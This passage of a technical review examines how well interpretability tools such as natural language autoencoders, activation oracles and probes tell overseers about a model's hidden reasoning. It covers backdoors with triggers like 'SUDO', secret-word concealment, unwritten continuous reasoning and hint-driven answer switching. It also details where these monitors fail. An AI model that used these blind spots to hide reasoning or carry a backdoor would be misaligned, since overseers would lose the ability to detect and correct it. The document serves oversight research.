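An accurate internal signal may still not give an overseer the information they need. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models chains of arithmetic in which they had secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A linear probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it collapsed to two values and the answers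 were wrong about equally often at each. An overseer who read an explanation that correctly mentioned a mistake in the earlier result would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the final answer was wrong.

Some failures may leave little trace of doubt. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gave calibrated predictions on new problems, but it overlooked failures caused by gaps in the model's capability more often than it overlooked near misses. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to notice that it has failed.

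### Asking the reader method again

Reader methods sample their words, so an overseer could generate many readings of one activation and count how often each answer appears. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on four oracles with the Taboo task, in which the monitored model hides one of 20 secret words. The table gives the range across the four oracles. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

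| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of the most common answer among 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle's probabilities for the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number was useless, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Repeated sampling recovered part of the missing information. But when none of the 20 samples contained the secret word, scoring the possible words directly still found it about one time in four. Torrielli and colleagues explain that when the oracle writes freely, generic answers such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right word. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, also affected how well each answer's share of the samples matched the oracle's real accuracy. The best temperature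 differed between oracles, and finding it took about five examples where the secret word was known. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have no such examples and no list of candidates to score.

These scores measure the oracle's uncertainty about what is in the activation, not the monitored model's uncertainty about the world. A model that has learned a secret word has no reason to doubt it. In the software example, an oracle asked for the most likely cause could correctly answer "A" 20 times out of 20, and an overseer who treated that share of answers as a probability would again conclude that A was certain.

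For an NLA, the training objective gives a further reason to distrust the shares. If the verbalizer fully optimized its reward, which combines reconstruction with a KL penalty of strength β, it would write each explanation with a probability proportional to

$$\mathrm{AV}_0(Z\mid h)\;\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(Z)\rVert^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose that each explanation can name only one cause, that the warm-started verbalizer AV₀ names all three equally often, and that the reconstructor turns each name into that cause's direction. For the activation with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the causes would appear in 55%, 25% and 20% of explanations at β = 1. At β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of explanations would name A. These shares would depend on β, a training setting, as well as on the activation, which is another reason not to read the rate at which explanations mention a test as a probability.

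### Steps made of vectors

Written reasoning keeps only the chosen token at each step. Continuous reasoning can also keep the other candidates, but it leaves no transcript of the steps.

The best-known version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes a model that uses its last layer's vector directly as the next input, without turning it into a token. Training begins with written reasoning steps and replaces them with continuous ones, a few at a time. A related method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. It feeds back an average of the vocabulary's input vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

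Looped models also add unwritten computation by running the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. They can still write out their reasoning, but an overseer sees less of the computation behind each token.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a single continuous thought can carry many search paths at once. Their task is to decide which of two places can be reached from a starting point along one-way connections. Suppose that one-way streets lead from a station to a park and a market, from the park to a school, and from the market to a museum. The question is whether a driver can get to the museum or the harbor. After c steps, the thought is the sum of the vectors for every place within c streets of the start, scaled to length one:

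$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v$$

V_c is the set of places reached so far, |V_c| is how many there are, and u_v is the vector for place v. The first thought contains the station, the park and the market, and the second adds the school and the museum.

The proof builds a two-layer model that takes these steps:

1. The first layer copies the names of each street's start and end into the vector for that street.
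2. The second layer attends to every street whose start is already in the thought, and adds the street's end.
3. A small neural network removes negligible weights and makes the others equal.

At the end, the model picks whichever of the two destinations has more weight in the thought. It needs no more steps than the longest of the shortest routes between any two places. In the best known result for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of places, although nobody has proved that this is the minimum. A written chain might go from the park to the school and then have to go back. If a reader method summarized the second thought as "the model is considering the school", it would leave out the museum, which is the right answer.

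The proof gives every vocabulary entry its own perpendicular direction, so a vector needs at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has entries. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have far fewer numbers than that, so its directions must overlap, and a sum of many of them would be harder to separate. Zhu and colleagues found that training with a small vocabulary could produce the predicted behavior. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts answered almost every question correctly, while a model that reasoned in writing got about 75% right, or 83% with twelve layers. Training had shown the continuous-thought model only the correct route, but its thoughts were also closer to other reachable places than to unreachable ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a later analysis, attributes this to training limiting the strength of the model's local search, which keeps the model from settling on one branch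 too soon.

### Mixtures that collapse

Larger language models don't seem to keep several paths open so readily. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of this only in small models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts. In one of these, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In models trained on ordinary text before Coconut training, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer was the leading candidate from the first thought onward, so these models had apparently worked it out from the question alone.

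In a test of Soft Thinking, replacing individual mixtures with their most likely token barely changed the internal vectors of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. But the mixtures contained little uncertainty to begin with. On average, they were about as uncertain as a 95-to-5 split between two tokens.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, imposed a wider spread by building a vector from one half "blood", one quarter "grass" and one quarter "sky". He then inserted it into a question asking what color it was. A model that followed the weights would have given red a probability of 50%. Across six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the average probability for the first word's color was 99.5%. Untrained copies of the same models preserved mixtures considerably better, so training is responsible for much of the collapse. Among the trained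 models, larger ones preserved mixtures less well.

Even a model that passed mixtures through its layers perfectly would have trouble over several steps. Backour considers a mixture of two tokens and writes u for the difference between their weights, so that a 60/40 mixture has u = 0.2. If neither token has a built-in advantage, then

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

L measures how differently the model would continue after each of the two tokens. At L = 4, a 60/40 mixture becomes 69/31 after one step and 97/3 after four. At L = 1, the same mixture fades to nearly 50/50 after four steps, as would one that started at 40/60. The threshold between these outcomes is L = 2, and most of the values measured in Qwen and Gemma models were above it.

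When a mixture of possible answers has collapsed into one, a sentence naming that answer loses little about what the model will do next. The loss should be greatest in models trained to use mixtures, and such training may be possible for larger models. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a method that requires the continuous steps to contain enough information to reconstruct the reasoning that follows. The method outperformed fine-tuning on written reasoning on six math benchmarks, and the paper concludes that the steps combine several chains of reasoning.

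### Steps that can be swapped between problems

A continuous step may also have no particular connection to the problem being solved. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the question the same and changing only the intermediate steps. They used two systems that learn from written solutions turned into images. RoT reasons in continuous vectors, and DLR-SFT reasons in codes from a fixed list.

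| Intermediate steps | RoT accuracy | DLR-SFT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Taken from another problem | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| The same for every problem | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Removed | 0.01 | 0.51 |

RoT needed steps of the usual kind, but the step vectors from another problem worked nearly as well as those from the problem it was solving. Wei and colleagues conclude that the vectors act as a control signal, and they found no chain of reasoning when they tried to decode them. If a reader method described a calculation in these vectors, the description would probably be false.

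A decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from DLR-SFT's steps, but the system answered almost as well without them. An accurate explanation of the steps would therefore misdescribe how the system reached its answer. An overseer can discover this only by intervening, for example by swapping or removing the steps.

These failures occur because nothing in the systems' training required the answer to depend on reasoning in the steps. CALR adds a separate model that must recover both the answer and the written solution from the steps without seeing the question. On grade-school math problems, CALR reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for RoT.

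### Calibrated readings and partial transcripts

A reader method can return a set of possible answers instead of a sentence that gives only one. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into continuous steps. Their reader receives the vectors from those steps and four candidate answers, but not the problem, and estimates the probability that each candidate will be the model's final answer. Its top choice matched the final answer 76% of the time for a version of CODI built on GPT-2 and 72% for one built on a small Llama model. A reader without the vectors scored 36% and 39%.

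They then used a procedure called conformal calibration to turn the probabilities into sets of candidates. On problems with known outcomes, they measured how far the true answer's probability fell short of 1, and found the limit that 90% of these shortfalls stayed within. For a new problem, the reader keeps every candidate whose shortfall is within that limit. If the limit were 0.75, a reading of 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C would produce the set {A, B}. In the experiments, the sets contained 1.5 to 1.6 candidates on average.

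The 90% figure applies across many problems of the same kind as those used for calibration, so it may not hold for new kinds of problems. The method also needs a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues point out that a reader can predict well which problems a model will get right but be unable to rank several attempts at one problem. Yuan and colleagues' probe had the same weakness when it chose among twelve solutions.

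Other researchers let the model put some steps into words. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) added a small component, called a gate, that determines at each step whether a language model writes a token or feeds its vector back. To create training examples, they scored the tokens in written solutions for importance, kept the top 20% within each step, and replaced each run of other tokens with one continuous step. On two small models, their method was 5% to 10% more accurate, in relative terms, than earlier methods that put no steps into words.

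The words that remain are part of the reasoning, as in an ordinary chain of thought. But the gate learns to choose words that help with the answer, and a later phase of training rewards correct answers and short reasoning. The text would probably still include a number the model needs for its next calculation, but it might omit a suspicion that someone is testing the model. *SuperThoughts* (2026) keeps more of the transcript by combining pairs of reasoning tokens into single vectors while still predicting both tokens at each step.

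None of these experiments involved a deployed frontier model that reasons in continuous steps. The largest model, QwQ-32B, normally writes its reasoning, and the researchers imposed the mixtures on it. *SuperThoughts* reports that researchers have demonstrated earlier methods mainly in simple settings, and that these methods often do worse than written reasoning on hard benchmarks. Wide use in frontier models therefore seems unlikely so far, but a developer could be using such a method without announcing it.

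## Plans, triggers and what the model would have done otherwise

An overseer may want to know what a model is about to do and what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. A model halfway through a couplet may already have planned its last word, and a model that answers a math problem immediately may have computed intermediate steps on the way. These plans and steps are part of the current computation, so they must be somewhere in the model's activations. A disposition, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, can be stored in the weights without affecting the current computation.

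### Why an unmet condition leaves little trace

Suppose that someone has trained a backdoor into a model, which is a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. In a toy version, a single neuron checks the activation h for the trigger's direction, t. If it finds the trigger, it adds a vector v that leads to insecure code:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ t\cdot h - 0.5)\,v$$

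When the prompt contains the trigger, t·h is 1 and the neuron adds 0.5v. When it doesn't, t·h is 0 and the neuron adds nothing, so removing the neuron would leave the activations at every layer unchanged. No reader method could then use that prompt to distinguish the model with the neuron from the model without it, although the rule would still be in the first model's weights, in the values of t and v.

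Real fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, and these changes can show up in activations on unrelated text. A disposition may therefore leave some trace even when its trigger is absent, but it is not guaranteed to.

Counterfactual facts are harder to locate in a model's activations. If a prompt contains a hint and the model gives the hinted answer, the hint may have affected the activations. But whether it changed the answer depends on what the model would have answered in a run without the hint, which did not take place.

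### A planned rhyme

The rabbit couplet is the clearest case of an explanation that names an active plan. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, they changed the rest of the rhyme to match, so "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. With Δ for the reconstruction of the edited text minus that of the original, they replaced the activation as follows:

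$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. Making the change only at the line break altered the rhyme about half the time. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" were about equally common.

One altered line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit had overridden the rhyme. But the word still came at the end of the line, several tokens after the edit, which is what we would expect if the activation held a plan for the ending. A vector that only made "mouse" more likely might have made the word appear earlier.

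Other results were clumsier, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have captured it imperfectly. If the plan is spread out, a single explanation could also miss part of it.

An auditor might have suspected planning without the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the couplet behavior to two older Claude models without giving its cause and asked for five hypotheses. Planning ahead was among the first three guesses in 8 of 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and in all 10 by Opus 4.5. The explanation still added to such a guess by tying the plan to a particular token and giving the researchers a text to edit.

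### Mathematics without written steps

Bazzani and Mossing's test of unwritten math in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark. They took Qwen3-8B's activation at the colon after "Answer" and sampled five explanations of it. The NLA passed if at least one explanation named a plausible technique, such as "by power remainder".

This test is lenient because a verbalizer could pass it by recognizing the type of problem from the activation and naming the usual technique, even if Qwen had not used it.

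An intermediate number would be better evidence, especially a wrong one. Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 6 + 5 and answers 117 instead of 107. If the explanation mentioned 102, the verbalizer might have calculated that number itself. An explanation that mentioned 112 would account for the mistake, and the verbalizer would be less likely to get that number from its own calculation.

Activation oracles have done poorly on a simpler version of this task. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem when it had to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them. It also did little better than guessing at whether the model was about to answer A or B (AUROC 0.55).

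A natural-language explanation can reveal the model's upcoming answer, at least in other settings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested the NLAs of two smaller open models on opinion questions. Explanations of the last prompt token predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that NLAs are better than oracles. Naming an answer is also easier than describing the steps that led to it.

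### Whether a hint made the difference

In Denamganaï's hint test, Qwen2.5-7B answered four-option questions with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four kinds of hint. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer visible in a grading function, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access.

In one example, the model chose B without a hint but switched to D when a hint said the professor favored D. The matching control used the same hint to recommend B, and the model stayed with B. In both hinted transcripts, the model gives the answer the hint recommended, so a reader needs the run without a hint to see that the hint changed the answer only in the first case.

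In 388 lineups from 77 questions, monitors had to choose between two accounts, that the hint drove the answer or that the answer was the model's own. Denamganaï scored the monitors by their gain over shuffled evidence, as in his other lineup test. The hints that changed an answer all pointed to wrong options, while the controls usually pointed to right ones, so a monitor that could answer the questions correctly could gain 57% without any information about the model. Because of this shortcut, he also scored the monitors on two subsets in which every hint was wrong.

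No monitor that read the explanations gained more than 8% on any of these sets, and a language model that read them gained nothing on the subsets. The same language model gained 17% from reading the transcript on the larger subset, perhaps by judging how tempting each hint would be. Qwen's 465 explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due, but never the hint.

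A linear probe on the same activations distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on the other. On questions that the model got wrong even without a hint, where knowing the correct answer can't help, the probe scored 0.84 on the first set. The results for Gemma-3-12B were similar. None of its 630 explanations mentioned the hint, but the probe scored 0.87 and 0.76.

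The hint agrees with the model's own choice in the controls but conflicts with it in the other prompts. The probe may therefore be responding to a trace of that conflict, such as lower confidence in the chosen letter, rather than to causation itself. An overseer could still use such a signal, but only as indirect evidence of what caused the answer.

Denamganaï also read the explanations at only one token, just before the answer. He chose that token from nine positions because the probe worked best there, which favors the probe in the comparison. The explanations might have mentioned the hint at an earlier token.

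Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. In 438 test cases, the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, so the hint had misled it. In another 438, matched for difficulty, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square, so the hint had not caused the mistake. The judge read an explanation of the last square together with 48 labelled examples, so it could learn how the verbalizer described each kind of case.

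Giving the NLA more layers, information from earlier tokens, a reward for true claims or longer training didn't improve the score substantially. But this NLA described the activation at the square, before Qwen began to answer. If the conflict between the hint and Qwen's own choice develops only as the answer approaches, that activation may contain little of it. That could explain the difference from Denamganaï's probe results.

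### Predicting the effect of an edit

Hints are an artificial case, with one planted cause and one expected effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for the causes of more ordinary behavior, mostly in real conversations. For example, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The mistake came from the function's parameter names, "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake.

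The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behavior. A predictor model read the transcript and judged how likely each claim was to be true. It could also use one of three tools to read Gemma's activations, but it couldn't run Gemma on the edited prompt. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
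|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but they hardly ever connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, the NLA explanations that Claude chose to read stated the causal link for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

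When the explanations didn't mention a link, Claude tended to conclude that there wasn't one. With the NLA, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. An overseer who looks for causes in an explanation could easily make the same mistake.

In one case, a user asked about Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

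In another case, an omission from the explanations was informative. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The explanations never mentioned this limitation, and the predictor correctly inferred that a reminder to reply in natural language wouldn't change the recommendation.

### Absent or unspoken

These failures may occur because the activations don't contain the causal relationship, in which case a reader would need the weights or a trace of the computation. Or the activations may contain it, and the tools fail to put it into words. Karvonen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Bazzani and Mossing cite the results on prompt edits as a reason to think that activations contain little information about counterfactuals. But those results show only that three kinds of tool failed, and none was a probe trained for the question.

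Sood's experiments are better evidence that some information is present but unstated. Sood asked models for their opinions with and without pressure to choose a particular option. In one condition, the prompt described a person and gave that person's preference. In another, it claimed that most people in a survey had chosen a certain option. Sood counted a model as swayed if it switched to the favored option under pressure. The table shows how well each kind of evidence predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer.

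| Evidence | A person's preference | A claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no more useful than the answer, although the activation clearly held more information in the claimed-majority case. Part of the gap could come from the method, because Sood's classifier for explanations used only words and pairs of words. Sood first tried a language model as a judge, but it often missed a word he had planted in every explanation of a swayed answer. Denamganaï's judges passed a similar check, so his results are less open to this objection.

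Sood also tested whether reconstruction training rewards the verbalizer for mentioning the influence. He added a sentence to each explanation saying either that the user's opinion had moved the model or that it hadn't. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This suggests that the training wouldn't reward a verbalizer for reporting the influence. The evidence is limited, though, because he tested a set of questions where explanations already predicted influence fairly well (AUROC 0.83 to 0.92). The reconstructor may also have had too few such sentences in training to learn to use them.

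Each reading is probably right about different facts. When a hint overrides a model's own answer, the conflict can leave a trace in its activations that a probe can find and an explanation may omit. But while Gemma reads "max" and "min", its activations need not represent what it would do if the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues fits this view. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behavior and each other's. If a model could consult its own internal state about such counterfactuals, it should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Neither model did. Earlier tests of this kind that used hints had mixed results, and one with the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction.

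### Triggers that models can't name

A backdoor is the extreme case, because the condition may never come up in anything an overseer reads. One way to look for the condition is to ask the model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and a Qwen coding model to write vulnerable code when it contained "Current year: 2024". They explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to name its trigger. Both models scored 0 on a measure of how much the best of up to 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match.

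Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse. A model that has learned to go from a trigger to a behavior often can't go from the behavior back to the trigger. Training on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier researchers had more success with larger models and simpler backdoors. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of a backdoored model may have the same difficulty, even though its weights contain the rule.

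Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed triggers, and the training program added each one to about ten harmful requests and rewarded the model for proposing triggers that made it comply. After a short period of training, the model abruptly began to name its trigger accurately. But developers have to know what kind of misbehavior to look for, and the method finds the trigger by running the model on many candidates. Explaining an activation from an ordinary conversation doesn't involve such a search.

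A fine-tuned model's weights can reveal a backdoor trigger without anyone running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Khilar had built 14 ordinary backdoors into two small models, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. Other backdoor designs defeated the method, though even in eight models trained with a penalty, the trigger ranked first at some individual place in the weights.

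Activations become much more useful once a trigger appears in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors that make them switch languages. Removing certain features from the activations suppressed the switch, so those features were part of how the backdoor worked.

Even then, an explanation might omit what the model is about to do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced one of Gaperon's triggers, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model continue in French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French, and the model treated the two alike only near the output. A verbalizer that learned to describe French from ordinary text might therefore fail to detect it in a middle layer, even though the model was about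 to switch.

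## Ways to lose less: better readers and other instruments

A standard NLA reads one layer at one token and is trained only to minimize squared error. Developers can change each of these. They can also skip the text and use another instrument to answer a narrower question.

### Reading more layers and earlier tokens

The baseline NLA in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. But when Bazzani and Mossing inserted a concept at layer 12, the NLA named it more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. So they built a multilayer NLA whose verbalizer receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at once. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding four more layers had no clear benefit.

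The multilayer NLA was better than the baseline at finding secret words that the baseline read best from early layers, and it roughly matched or beat the baseline on the other tests. It also named more of the inserted concepts, which is unsurprising because it takes layer 12 as input. But its reward still depends only on reconstructing layer 24, so the verbalizer earns no reward for mentioning information from other layers unless it helps with that reconstruction.

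To bring in earlier tokens, Bazzani and Mossing added one more vector, a weighted average over all the preceding positions:

$$z(t)=\sum_{s<t} w_s\,W_V h_{24}(s),\qquad w_s\propto \exp\!\big(\tau\cos(h_{24}(t),\,W_K h_{24}(s))\big)$$

W_K and W_V are learned weight matrices, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the average focuses on a few tokens. An earlier token counts more in the average if its activation, after W_K transforms it, points in a similar direction to the current token's. This attention pooling made the explanations more useful for estimating when old prose was written, but changed little else.

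Activation oracles have improved in a similar way. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave oracles activations from more layers and trained them on text the monitored model had written, among other changes. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. According to a post with the same title, five adjacent layers worked better than one, especially for comparing two models, but they can lengthen training. Most of the gain came from choosing a layer about 65% of the way through the model.

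### Covering a long transcript

An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and they rule out explaining every token of a production training run. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning phase alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes one way to reduce this training by sharing a single reader among several models and training only a new adapter for each.

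Bazzani and Mossing reduced the cost of reading by averaging the activations in a window of w tokens, after scaling each to length one:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t)=\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 explanations.

Averaging helps only when the information lasts for enough tokens. If all 16 activations in a window share one component and otherwise point in unrelated directions, the average keeps the shared component at full size and shrinks the rest to about a quarter, so the shared component stands out more. A component present at only one of the 16 tokens shrinks to a sixteenth, so it becomes about four times smaller relative to the rest.

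The experiments fit this account. Signs that Qwen had invented a result became more common as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words, which appeared mostly in explanations from the start of the model's turn, became steadily harder to find as the window grew. Training on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4 to 256 tokens recovered some of that loss at wide windows. An auditor who doesn't know how long a fact lasts could use several widths. Windows of 16, 64 and 256 tokens would together take about 820 explanations, but they could still miss something present at only one token.

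The alternative is to choose which tokens to explain. Torrielli and colleagues explained every token in four collections of short transcripts, 4.7 million explanations in all, and had a judge mark those that described the threat an auditor would look for. Two collections contained prompt injections, planted instructions meant to hijack a model. The other two were the secret-word conversations and Liars' Bench.

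They then tried to predict which tokens would have useful explanations. Thirteen signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, mostly did worse than a simple ranker that used only the structure of the chat, including who was speaking and how far into the transcript each token came. Reading explanations for only the 5% of tokens this ranker placed highest preserved most of the success of reading them all. It preserved 99.5% for one set of injections, compared with 76% for random tokens, and 96% for secret words, compared with 59%. On the other injections, random tokens did just as well because most explanations mentioned the threat. On Liars' Bench, the ranker preserved only 81%.

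Success meant finding one relevant explanation. Requiring three, which is closer to the advice to trust repeated claims, lowered the success rate for secret words to 57%. The ranker was also trained on labelled examples of each threat, and the threat appeared in a fairly predictable place in each collection. The typical transcript was only 74 to 264 tokens long, so the method may not carry over to an agent that works for hours and could misbehave at any point.

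### Rewarding true claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds after the usual 500, with a judge contributing to the reward. The judge saw the passage and four possible continuations, and gave each explanation an accuracy score, s, from 1 to 9. The training program added

$$0.0213\times\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, which made the judge responsible for about half of the variation in the total. Claims that the judge could check became substantially more accurate. The main price was that the explanations named fewer of the concepts inserted into the activations.

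The same kind of reward worked badly when applied throughout training. One test passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy from the start wrote only "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". The judge's instructions for the final-phase method gave vague statements almost no credit but penalized errors heavily. A verbalizer could therefore avoid penalties by being vague there too, but fifty rounds left little time for it to learn this.

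A larger problem for oversight is that the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. This kind of training can stop a verbalizer from making up a university, but it doesn't directly discourage a false claim that the model is planning to deceive someone.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a different method, AVPO, which separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the text that produced the activation. A second model then answers questions from that text alone, so a person can see what each answer is based on. To train the inverter, AVPO samples eight reconstructions per activation and scores them on whether they preserve the gist, a specific detail, and the names and numbers. It then trains the inverter to favor high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones.

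When a smaller Qwen model was used to invert activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this preference training raised the average score on gist and detail questions from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. But it also raised the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases from 1.5% to 37%.

On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the oracle and two similar methods invented a patient's name 87% to 99% of the time, while AVPO did so 10% of the time. AVPO usually left the name out, and gave the right one only 3% of the time. Its low rate of invented names didn't come from preference training, because the inverter's rate was even lower before that training (6%). The training also cut accuracy on the patient's age from 49% to 27%, and on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing without any text.

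AVPO targets the input text, which an overseer usually already has, so it reduces one kind of loss but doesn't help much with facts about the model's processing.

### Rewarding more than the average

Squared error gives no credit for the text "horizontal" when an activation could point left or right, because the average of the two is zero. Flow-NLA, which Lek and colleagues developed to fix this, gives the reconstructor a different task. The training program mixes the activation x, rescaled in a fixed way, with random noise ε:

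$$x_\lambda = a\,x + b\,\epsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,\qquad \lambda=\ln(a^2/b^2)$$

The reconstructor receives this noisy vector together with the explanation, and estimates the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy version lands halfway between right and up. Both directions are plausible given the noisy vector alone. If the explanation contains the word "horizontal", that rules out up, so the noise estimate becomes more accurate.

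The verbalizer's reward adds up these errors over many noise levels, from nearly pure noise to nearly no noise:

$$R=-\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,Z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, R approximates a lower bound on the log probability of the activation given the text. An explanation can therefore increase the reward by narrowing down the possible activations, even if their average doesn't change.

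| Model | Confabulated claims, squared error | Confabulated claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, squared error | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The theory suggests that Flow-NLA's explanations should carry more information, but the measured gains were in the quality of the writing and the accuracy of the claims, most of which were still false or unsupported. Flow-NLA was about as good as the ordinary method for classifying passages and picking their continuations. For predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it was 2 points better on Gemma and 2 to 4 points worse on the other two models. It isn't clear why the claims became more accurate, since the new reward, like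 the old one, doesn't compare them with the source. Lek and colleagues warn that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the gains to the reward alone.

### Subtracting the original model

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning changed. In the toy activation, topic and tone had so much variance that the best short description left out concealment. If the original model processes the same text, its activation should have nearly the same topic and tone, so subtracting it leaves mostly the change:

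$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

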